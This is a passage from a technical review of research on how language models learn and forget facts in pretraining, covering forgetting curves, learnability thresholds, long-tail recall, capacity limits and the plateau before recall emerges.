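### What each exposure adds

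The log probability jumped after each exposure and then declined for all three kinds of item. The gains built up over ten exposures because the model never fully lost one gain before the next. The jumps were largest for memorization, smaller for rewording and smallest for composition. When the model trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies, the gap between memorization and rewording almost disappeared.

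The first exposure to a passage produced the largest gain, and each later exposure produced a smaller gain of about the same size, so passages that appeared only once had the highest average effectivity.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller model, even when both used the same initial learning rate. Later checkpoints didn't gain more than earlier ones. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint behaved too erratically for the team to fit a reliable forgetting curve to most of its results.

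This cycle of gain and loss suggests one reason why models learn common grammar early. Plural subjects with plural verbs occur in almost every batch of 4.2 million tokens, so training regularly reinforces agreement. A little-known fact appears much less often, and the model may forget much of what it learned from one exposure before the next. However, the experiment didn't directly compare facts with grammar. It also didn't test whether the models could produce the invented facts as answers, which a rise in log probability doesn't guarantee.

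### The shape of the forgetting curve

Chang and colleagues plotted the average retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak. The points lay close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ above 0.80 for memorization and rewording and above 0.65 for composition. They call this a power law, but a straight line on such a plot is a logarithmic law:

$$\mathcal{R}(t) \approx a \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)$$

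Here $a$ is the decay constant, and $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the line reaches zero. A power law, $\mathcal{R}(t) = Ct^{-b}$, gives a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic, and it never reaches zero.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its numbers settle the question. For memorization items after verbatim repetition, at the 500-billion-token checkpoint of the larger model, an appendix puts the zero point at 11.02, in units of "log(Tokens)". As a natural logarithm this would be about 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch. In base 10 it is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The decay constant for the same case is 0.25, which gives

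$$\mathcal{R}(100) \approx 0.25 \log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{100} \approx 0.60, \qquad \mathcal{R}(1{,}000) \approx 0.25 \log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 0.35$$

The model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. It loses as much in the 90 steps from 10 to 100 as in the 900 steps from 100 to 1,000. If the ten exposures had made an answer 20 times as probable, it would still be about 6 times as probable after 100 steps, and 2.8 times after 1,000.

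The measurements ended after 1,500 steps, so the zero point at 25,000 steps is an extrapolation. A true power law through the same two values would give almost the same value at 1,500 steps (0.32 instead of 0.31), but 16% of the gain would remain at 25,000 steps. The difference matters because Chang and colleagues use the zero point to estimate the learnability threshold, the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still build up knowledge of a fact.

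A close fit to existing data doesn't prove that a curve is the right one. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) compared the two classic curves, a power law and an exponential, on a network that learned a series of image tasks. The power law fitted the original data far better, with a mean squared error of 0.0045 against 0.0198 for the exponential. On new data, the exponential was slightly better, with an error of 0.0192 against 0.0232.

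In the earlier paper *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that forgetting stops before everything is gone. They trained models repeatedly on a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, inserted new text once, and tracked the share of its tokens that the model ranked first. This share fell quickly, then more slowly, and approached a floor that they call the forgetting baseline. The floor was higher in larger models.

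Part of that floor probably isn't memory, because a model can predict many words of a text it has never trained on, and a larger model can usually predict more. Retainability avoids this problem by subtracting the level before the first exposure. The choice of measure also matters. Tirumala and colleagues found in many of their runs that the loss on the inserted text was still getting worse while the share of top-ranked tokens was levelling off.

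Bordt and Pawelczyk used a better control, a second model that started from the same random parameters and trained on the same data except for the inserted texts. After the first model had trained once on a batch, its loss on that batch dropped sharply and then rose back to the control's level. This suggests that a single exposure has almost no lasting effect. The effect of heavy repetition can last longer. They also inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in training, and for those repeated 144 times they could still detect an effect about 150 billion tokens later.

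### Repetition and paraphrase

The decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model range from 0.14 to 0.26. A higher value means that the model loses its gain faster.

| Exposures | Test items | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Verbatim | Rewording | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Verbatim | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
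| Paraphrased | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Rewording | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Each exposure improved performance least on composition items, but those gains also decayed most slowly, except with paraphrased exposures at the last checkpoint. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of item, but those gains faded faster. A thousand steps after the insertions stopped, performance was similar for repeated and paraphrased passages.

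Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from the training text improves models. But the advantage of paraphrases is not very consistent. In the table, paraphrased exposures have the lower decay constant in seven of nine comparisons, with one tie and one reversal. In the smaller model at 500 billion tokens, paraphrases led to slightly faster forgetting on memorization and rewording. With smaller batches, the difference between verbatim and paraphrased exposures nearly disappeared.

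A model can also forget one example faster than another and still retain more of it. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that models forget repeated examples more slowly, which looks like the opposite result. They measured forgetting by how well an attacker could detect that a model had trained on a particular example. They inserted strings of random tokens, each between 1 and 100 times, into the training data of a language model with 110 million parameters. Strings with more copies were easier to detect at first and took longer to fall to a given level of detectability. In an image model, the attack was still more precise 20,000 steps after ten repetitions than 200 steps after a single one.

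The two findings are compatible because retainability measures the fraction of a gain that remains, while the attack measures an absolute level. Suppose verbatim copies raise one passage's log probability by 4 units and paraphrases raise another's by 2, with decay constants of 0.25 and 0.20 per tenfold increase in time. The first gain falls to 1 unit after losing 75%, which takes three tenfold increases. The second falls to 1 unit after losing 50%, which takes two and a half. The verbatim passage therefore decays faster in relative terms but takes about three times as long to fall to the same level. The experiments also differ because Jagielski and colleagues changed the number of copies, while Chang and colleagues changed the wording and kept the number at ten.

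A later experiment found a much larger benefit from varied wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, by adjusting a small set of added parameters. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier nineteen if it had trained on repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had trained on varied examples. The questions included paraphrases and applications of the facts, which varied examples may have helped the model answer from the start, so the gap may reflect better learning as well as slower forgetting. The experiment also used a model that had already finished pretraining.

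Evidence on the spacing of repetitions is mixed. Tirumala and colleagues found that repeating a text before moving on raised the forgetting baseline by around a percentage point, whereas spreading repetitions out changed it by only about a tenth of a point, whatever the interval. *When to Review* (2026) reports more success with a schedule adapted from flashcard software. During continued pretraining, the schedule repeats examples that the model currently predicts poorly, which recovered accuracy on older knowledge that ordinary continued pretraining had lost. Choosing which examples to repeat may therefore matter more than repeating them at fixed intervals.

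### Batch size

Chang and colleagues also ran the experiment with 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the smaller batch size raised the decay constant from 0.25 to 0.31 for memorization after verbatim repetition, and from 0.15 to 0.26 for composition after paraphrased exposures. But at the earliest checkpoint, the constants for memorization and rewording after verbatim repetition stayed at 0.26 and 0.24.

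The zero point fell much further, from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion for verbatim memorization, a factor of 37. But a small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens, so the model takes sixteen times as many steps to get through the same text. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to 10,800, a factor of only 2.3. Most of the drop in tokens would have occurred even if the model had forgotten equally fast per step.

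Tokens are still the better unit for thinking about a training corpus, because a fact that makes up a fixed share of the text recurs after the same number of tokens on average, whatever the batch size. A gap of 300 million tokens is about 72 steps with the large batch, after which 64% of the gain remains, according to the fitted line. With the small batch, the same gap is about 1,140 steps, and 30% remains.

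This doesn't prove that large batches are better overall for learning facts. Each exposure produced a larger gain with the small batch, probably because the passage made up more of it, and retainability doesn't reflect that advantage. The team tested only two batch sizes and reset the optimizer for the smaller one, which made the first steps unstable. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) tested more sizes, but on a small regression problem with 40 data points. Larger batches reduced forgetting there until it levelled off above zero.

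### Learning rate and the position of a text

In the table of decay constants, the larger model appears to retain verbatim passages better at 1.5 trillion tokens than at earlier checkpoints. This is because the learning rate had fallen from 0.00028 at the first checkpoint to 0.0001 at the last, so each later batch disturbed the parameters less. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same constant learning rate, with the smaller batch, the decay constant for verbatim memorization rose instead, from 0.29 to 0.30 and then 0.35.

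Work on single batches supports this explanation. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) tracked batches from different points in a 256,000-step run and found that the model forgot batches seen near the end much more slowly, probably mainly because the learning rate was falling. Models trained with an optimizer that also averages over much older gradients forgot batches more slowly than models trained with AdamW. Jagielski and colleagues' image model forgot examples more slowly if they were inserted just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate than if they were inserted just after it. The earlier examples had changed the parameters at the full rate, and every later update was ten times weaker.

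A falling learning rate can also hide forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, compared models that had trained on an extra copy of a document with models that hadn't. At the end of training, the effect of a copy on the loss hardly depended on where in the first 90% of the run it had appeared. But in checkpoints saved during the run, the effect rose sharply after each copy and then decayed, with 68% of the peak left after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Late copies had a smaller initial effect because the learning rate was low, but the model also had less time to forget them. These two influences happened to cancel out under this learning-rate schedule.

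These percentages are well above the 35% that Chang and colleagues' line gives after 1,000 steps, but the starting points probably differ. The OLMo 2 study measured the effect at saved checkpoints, not after every step, so its "peak" may already exclude the fastest part of the decline. As an illustration, if Chang and colleagues' curve is measured relative to its value at 500 steps, it gives 72% at 1,500 steps, 41% at 5,000 and 15% at 14,000, which is close to the newer figures. The 500-step baseline is a convenient choice, and the last two values are extrapolated beyond the range that Chang and colleagues measured, but the two studies may be describing much the same curve.

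With other data and training settings, it can matter a great deal when a text appears in training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, some of them up to 256 times. When all the insertions fell in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they fell in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained with the same texts spread throughout. Facts repeated early in training may therefore be forgotten by the end.

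### Facts that come back

The smooth curves in these studies are averages, and single items can behave differently. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a model would reproduce at successive checkpoints. The model stopped reproducing some addresses and later reproduced them again. Others first became extractable while the model was training on different text. A model that fails to recall a fact at one checkpoint may therefore still hold information about it.

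Jagielski and colleagues found a related effect in a small image classifier. Ordinary attacks gradually became unable to detect whether the model had trained on a given example. But an attacker who knew the full training set and the order of the batches could replay the training with and without the example and compare the results, and this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 further passes through the data. The example had left a lasting trace in the parameters, even though the model's ordinary behaviour no longer revealed it.

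## How often a fact must appear before it is learned

Models partly forget a fact between exposures, so their knowledge of it can build up only if the gaps are shorter than the learnability threshold. Chang and colleagues suggest that many rare facts recur at longer intervals, and that a model therefore never learns them, however long it trains. Other studies look for a threshold in the total number of times a fact appears, or in its share of the training data.

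### The learnability threshold

Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain $g$ to the log probability of a fact, that exposures come $\Delta$ steps apart, and that each gain fades separately along the forgetting curve $\mathcal{R}(t)$. Just after the $n$-th exposure, the total gain is

$$G_n = g\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \mathcal{R}(k\Delta)\right)$$

If the curve reaches zero after $\tau$ steps and the gap is longer than $\tau$, every term in the sum is zero, so the total is $g$ after every exposure. If the gap is shorter than $\tau$, earlier exposures still contribute, and the total settles at a level that rises as the gap shrinks.

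To apply this to a corpus, one has to turn a number of mentions into a gap. If a fact appears $n$ times at even intervals in $D$ tokens of text, and each batch holds $B$ tokens, then

$$\Delta = \frac{D}{nB}$$

Training on a corpus of 2 trillion tokens with OLMo's batches of 4.2 million tokens would take about 477,000 steps. Real facts usually recur in different words, and the closest case in Chang and colleagues' experiment is a passage repeated in paraphrase and tested with reworded sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, their fitted line for this case has a decay constant of 0.23 and reaches zero after 87 billion tokens, or 20,800 steps.

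| Mentions in 2 trillion tokens | Tokens between mentions | Steps between mentions | Share of a gain left at the next mention | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 billion | 47,700 | 0 | 1.0 $g$ |
| 23 | 87 billion | 20,800 | 0 | 1.0 $g$ |
| 100 | 20 billion | 4,770 | 15% | 1.3 $g$ |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 477 | 38% | 5.1 $g$ |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 48 | 61% | 44 $g$ |

The threshold in this example is 23 mentions, but a fact that appears slightly more often hardly benefits. Even after 100 mentions, the model keeps little more than the gain from one mention. That estimate of the gain is too high, because gains must shrink as the log probability approaches zero.

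The figure of 87 billion tokens is also uncertain because, like the other zero points, it is an extrapolation, and Chang and colleagues never tested a gap anywhere near it. Under a true power law with the same values at 100 and 1,000 steps, the fact with 10 mentions would keep 12% of each gain until the next mention and end at 1.8 $g$. Some facts would then still build up too slowly to matter, but there would be no strict threshold.

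Uneven spacing makes the threshold even less sharp. If mentions fall at random, a fact whose average gap is twice the threshold still has 39% of its gaps below the threshold, and the model's memory of the fact can build up a little during those gaps.

Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimates, which come from inserting invented passages. They expect it to vary between types of fact, depending on how many related facts the text contains and whether it contains statements that conflict over time, such as those about who leads a country. Their estimates for the larger model range from 72 billion to more than a trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the test. The 1-billion-parameter model has a shorter threshold, 22 billion tokens in the case used for the table. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the larger model's threshold in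 that case drops to 2.5 billion tokens, so a fact would need about 800 mentions in the same corpus instead of 23.

### Long-tail recall

Most facts on the web appear rarely, and researchers call these the long tail. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

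Questions about obscure things do not seem to be inherently harder. Human annotators, who could read the relevant text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Language models showed the same pattern when the prompt included a paragraph with the answer.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model couldn't answer those either. Removing the documents cut both the corpus and the length of training by about 30%, which may account for part of the drop.

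Their counts are approximate. Of the 300 documents they read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest only mentioned both names.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models got larger. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people. That is almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they tested, so the estimate is less certain than the slow rate of improvement.

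This study used finished models. Biderman and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia checkpoints, counting only occurrences in the text each checkpoint had trained on so far. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy began to depend on frequency after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. The relationship was largely absent in smaller models.

They call this a phase change, but it may partly be an effect of the test. Answers were scored by exact match, and the small models rarely gave a correct one at any frequency. With nearly every score close to zero, the test could not show much effect of frequency. The log probabilities of answers about common things could already have been rising faster than those of answers about rarer things long before step 65,000.

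### Why string matching miscounts, and what LMEnt adds

To measure how often a fact must appear before a model learns it, researchers have to count its appearances, and searching for a string of characters gives inaccurate counts. For example, an article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Searching for the full name gives too low a count because it misses these mentions, while searching for "Buffalo" gives too high a count because it also finds the city and the animal.

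Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, avoided the problem by annotating the training text, English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens). They linked each mention of an entity to its unique identifier in Wikidata, a public database. The links came from Wikipedia editors' hyperlinks, an entity linker that uses context to identify which Buffalo a passage refers to, and a coreference program that connects phrases such as "the team" or "he" to an earlier name. The model never received the annotations, which the researchers used only to find the training steps in which an entity appeared.

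To check the method, they retrieved passages for 1,000 entities and had another language model judge whether each passage mentioned the entity. More than 97% did, even when the method returned many passages per entity. The share fell to 84% with an exact search for the standard name, and to 27% with a search that ignored capital letters and included every known alias. Adding aliases, a common way to find more mentions, mostly added false ones here.

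The team then trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on this text. They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. For each interval between tests, they counted the passages in which a question's subject and answer appeared together. They called a fact learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right over the interval, and forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

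The model learned more of the frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared over 1,000 times, and it learned 8% of those that appeared only 1 to 10 times. These figures don't fit a simple frequency threshold above which the model retains every fact and below which it learns none.

Some of the forgetting has simpler explanations, though. The model had learned more of the frequent facts, so it had more of them to forget. And when the correct answer and another answer are almost equally probable, the model's response can switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next with little change in the correct answer's probability.

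The model learned the highest share of facts in the last interval, from step 80,000 to 100,000, when the learning rate was lowest. A low rate slows forgetting, and many facts may already have been close to being the model's top prediction. The peak came in the last interval for facts about countries and one interval earlier for facts about religions.

The annotations also distinguish forms of mention. Among facts that appeared over 1,000 times, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of training steps that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. The model may therefore learn more from "Donald Trump" than from "he". This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing pronouns with names to test whether explicit names help.

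Larger LMEnt models were better at facts with at least 100 shared passages, but hardly better at rarer ones. Kandpal and colleagues found gains on rare facts, but they tested models of up to 176 billion parameters. The largest LMEnt model correctly answered 66% of questions about frequent facts but only 7.4% of all questions, because most PopQA questions are about rare facts.

### A score based on crawl years

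Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried to learn something about frequency without counting mentions. They used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If the web covers a piece of knowledge equally well every year, the eight models should find a sentence about it about equally probable. For each test question with its correct answer, they calculated a temporal variability score:

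$$\text{TVS} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \ell_y}{\text{mean of } \ell_y}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the negative log probability per token under the model for year $y$.

They scored 16,239 multiple-choice items from six benchmarks and compared the highest-scoring third with the lowest-scoring third, after matching for length. They then tracked accuracy on both groups across checkpoints of six other models, including Pythia and OLMo. Accuracy was about the same for both groups at the earliest checkpoints. By the end, it was higher on the more variable items in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

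If a high score marked rare knowledge, one would expect the opposite. The score measures only how much the likelihood varies between years, not how often a fact appears. The items are also about facts that don't change. One with a high score is about when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite, and one with a low score is about what changes the speed of a moving object.

Much of the lead comes from the formula, which divides an item's standard deviation by its mean. This favours items to which the yearly models already assign high probability, because their means are low. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an item with a mean of 1.0 scores 0.05, while one with a mean of 2.5 scores only 0.02. When Su and colleagues controlled for the mean, the lead shrank to 3.7 points. When they also controlled for how well the yearly models distinguished right answers from wrong ones, it shrank to 1.4 points, and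 the variable items led in only 22 of 36 cases. When they grouped items by standard deviation alone, the less variable items led.

The effect is more robust on the two ARC science exams and MMLU, which depend more on knowledge. With the mean controlled for, variable items still led on these tests in all 18 cases, by 6.9 points. The score may identify some knowledge that models learn late, but it can't show how many times a fact must appear to be learned.

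### Counts at which a relation becomes linear

Recall of a fact passes through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. Let $s$ be the vector for the subject in a middle layer, say for Miles Davis in "Miles Davis plays the", and let $o$ be the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The relation is linear if one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ work for nearly all its subjects:

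$$o \approx Ws + b$$

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how often subjects and objects must appear together before this holds. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation by averaging how the output changes when $s$ changes slightly. To test the result, they used $W$ to compute an edit to the subject's vector that should change the answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". They call the share of edits that succeed causality.

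They tested 24 relations in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They also tested these relations in the finished GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For OLMo, they searched the actual training batches and counted each sequence that contained both names. This is string matching, so the counts have the errors described above.

Causality rose with the average number of co-occurrences, with a correlation of 0.82. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo. Relations whose pairs had appeared that often in the first 41 billion tokens were already nearly linear by then. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the count matters regardless of the stage of training.

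The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so they don't mean that any one fact needs 1,000 mentions. Some pairs in a linear relation may have appeared only a few times. Recall also doesn't require linear structure. In the larger OLMo, star names and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and causality was 44%. Yet with five examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation 84% of the time, and nobody knows how it does this. For national foods, causality was higher than accuracy at one checkpoint, at 65% compared with 42%.

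### Limited capacity and sharp thresholds

Rare facts fail to build up partly because the model forgets them. Another reason is that a model has limited capacity, and a rare fact may not be worth storing.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models only on invented biographies, drawing each person's details at random from fixed lists, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth city from a list of 200 takes $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits. A birth date takes 16 bits, a university 8.2, a major 6.6 and an employer 8.0, which makes about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

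At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, from a study that separated memorization from generalization. A lack of total capacity is therefore unlikely to keep such a model from learning a poet's birthplace.

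A fact needs more exposures when other text competes for the model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful one, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. The gap shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the gap at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2.

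Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition with ordinary web text. They trained models with Pythia's design on a mixture in which a share $r$ of the tokens came from similar invented biographies. A 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing when $r$ was between 0.1 and 0.25, and its accuracy climbed steadily only above 0.3. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. With $r$ fixed, increasing the model size produced the same kind of jump in accuracy. The loss on the biographies showed these jumps too, so the exact-match test didn't create them.

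Limited storage capacity can't directly explain the failures. The 320,000 biographies contained roughly 15 million bits of information if the lists were about as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's. At 2 bits per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits, or 38 million if only the parameters outside its vocabulary tables count.

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for their weight. Suppose the model can store $M$ bits, and a given fact comes up with probability $p$ at a random point in the biographies. If biographies make up a fraction $r$ of the mixture, each additional bit of a fact that the model stores lowers the loss on the whole mixture by the same amount, $rp$, until it has stored every fact.

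Web text has diminishing returns. If the loss on it falls with capacity as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, which is the usual pattern in language models, then another bit lowers the loss on the mixture by $(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The first bits capture very common patterns and are worth a great deal, and later ones are worth less and less. A model that minimizes its total loss starts storing biographies only when

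$$rp > (1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$$

Below this point all the capacity goes to web text. Above it, all additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all, which is why the change is abrupt. When $r$ is small, solving for model size and for the mixing ratio gives the critical values

$$M_{\text{thres}} \propto \left(\frac{1}{rp}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad r_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

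Whether a model learns a single fact depends on the fact's frequency in the whole mixture, $f = rp$. The threshold frequency falls with model size $M$ as $f_{\text{thres}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. To test this, Gu and colleagues assigned very different frequencies to 100 groups of invented people and found the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. They estimated $\alpha = 0.283$ from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of −1.283. The measured exponent was −1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

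The prediction also roughly held in Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, with Wikipedia page views standing in for frequency. Other thresholds fall as models grow too. Merullo and colleagues' count fell by a factor of four from the smaller OLMo model to the larger, and so did the number of mentions implied by Chang and colleagues' gaps of 22 and 87 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues' exponent implies a drop by a factor of about nine for a sevenfold increase in size, but the three studies measure different things.

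The theory suggests removing some facts from the training data so that the model learns more of the rest. In the 410-million-parameter model, keeping all 1.28 million biographies left accuracy near zero at mixing ratios up to 0.3. Keeping a random 56% of them made each remaining one more frequent, and accuracy rose to 40%. When 62.5% were kept, the frequency was below the threshold and accuracy was almost zero. Restating facts from real Wikipedia biographies in a compact form had a similar effect. It roughly tripled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned 20 times as many.

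The knapsack argument describes an ideal learner at the end of training, so it doesn't predict the order in which a model learns things. But it does suggest why grammar has an advantage. A rule such as subject-verb agreement helps predict many sentences, so a bit of capacity used to store it lowers the loss far more than a bit used to store one person's employer. The argument also assumes that the facts share no information with the web text. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible with real collections such as Wikipedia, where different kinds of knowledge have different thresholds, although each fact may still have its own threshold.

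### Gap, count and share

The studies express their thresholds in different units and mean different things by "learned".

| Quantity | Estimate | Condition at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between exposures | 87 billion tokens, 7-billion-parameter OLMo (Chang and colleagues) | The gain from past exposures has faded to nothing |
| Total count | Average of 1,000 co-occurrences, 7-billion-parameter OLMo (Merullo and colleagues) | A relation is nearly linear |
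| Share of the mixture | About 0.3, 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies (Gu and colleagues) | Exact recall starts to rise |

Within one training run, a fact that makes up a larger share of the text usually has both a higher count and a shorter average gap between appearances. If a fact appears at a constant rate of $f$ times per token, the average gap is $1/f$ tokens and the count after $D$ tokens is $fD$. A correlation between frequency and accuracy therefore can't show which of these quantities matters. Training for longer separates the count from the other two, because the count rises while the gap and the share stay the same.

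Gu and colleagues ran this experiment at a mixing ratio of 0.2. They trained the 70-million-parameter model for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before, so that it trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy stayed near zero, so a high count is not enough by itself. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only about a third as many repetitions to fill a model that trained on nothing but biographies. As the mixing ratio $r$ fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at first in proportion to $1/r$, and then at least exponentially.

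A short gap between repetitions wasn't enough either. Each biography in that run appeared about every 160 million tokens, far more often than Chang and colleagues estimate is necessary. But their estimates come from much larger models, and nobody has measured the learnability threshold for a model this small.

A dataset's share of the training mix can also mislead, because the same share of 0.3 might cover a thousand facts or a million. Discarding some biographies moved the model across the threshold even though the mixing ratio stayed the same. The critical ratio of 0.3 therefore applies only to that model with that number of biographies, and it is better to compare how often each fact appears.

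Merullo and colleagues' finding that the count matters at any stage is harder to reconcile with forgetting. A pair that appears 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens recurs about every 10 steps, while one that takes 2 trillion tokens to appear 1,000 times recurs about every 480. If forgetting works as in the simple model at the start of this section, the first pair should be learned much better. One possible explanation is that a linear relation draws on many facts at once, so training on one pair helps maintain the structure for the others. Another is that 24 relations at eight checkpoints are too few to reveal an effect of spacing.

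## Why recall can stall before it starts

Early in training, a model may gain almost nothing from seeing a fact, because it doesn't yet have a working recall circuit to connect a name with what its parameters store about it. Estimates of how often a fact must appear assume instead that the model gains something from every exposure. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies. Recall of individual facts plateaued for a long time before it began to improve.

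### Biographies and the no-knowledge baseline

Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers drew every attribute at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics," with the sentences in random order. For each person, the researchers kept five of each attribute's 25 sentence templates for testing, so a model couldn't succeed just by repeating a sentence from training. The name and the type of attribute always came before the value, so predicting the value tested recall.

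The main model was a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables. It trained for 16,000 steps on batches of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies for each of the 64,000 people. Storage capacity wasn't a constraint, since everyone's attributes together would take up less than 5% of what a model of this size can hold.

The team compared the loss on the attribute values with a no-knowledge baseline. This is the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about any particular person. It equals the entropy of the distribution of values:

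$$L_0 = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

There are 100 equally likely majors, so the best prediction without knowing the person gives each a probability of 0.01, for a baseline loss of $\ln 100 = 4.61$. A model that makes the same prediction $q$ for everyone has an average loss of $-\sum_a p(a) \ln q(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the true probability of major $a$. This loss is lowest when $q = p$, so it can't go below the baseline.

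| Attribute | Possible values | Baseline loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.22 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.68 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.68 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.21 |
| University | 200 | 5.30 |
| Major | 100 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 6.78 |

There are so many birth dates because the program drew the year, month and day separately and allowed dates like February 31. If the average loss falls below 6.78, the model must have learned something about particular people.

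### Three phases

The loss went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which values go with which attribute, and the loss fell to the baseline. In the second, the loss stayed at the baseline while accuracy remained close to zero. In the third, the model gradually learned which values belong to which person.

The same pattern appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention. The length of the plateau depended mainly on the data. It grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the team varied from 4,000 to 256,000. By the end of the plateau, the model had therefore trained on roughly the same number of biographies per person, whatever the population size.

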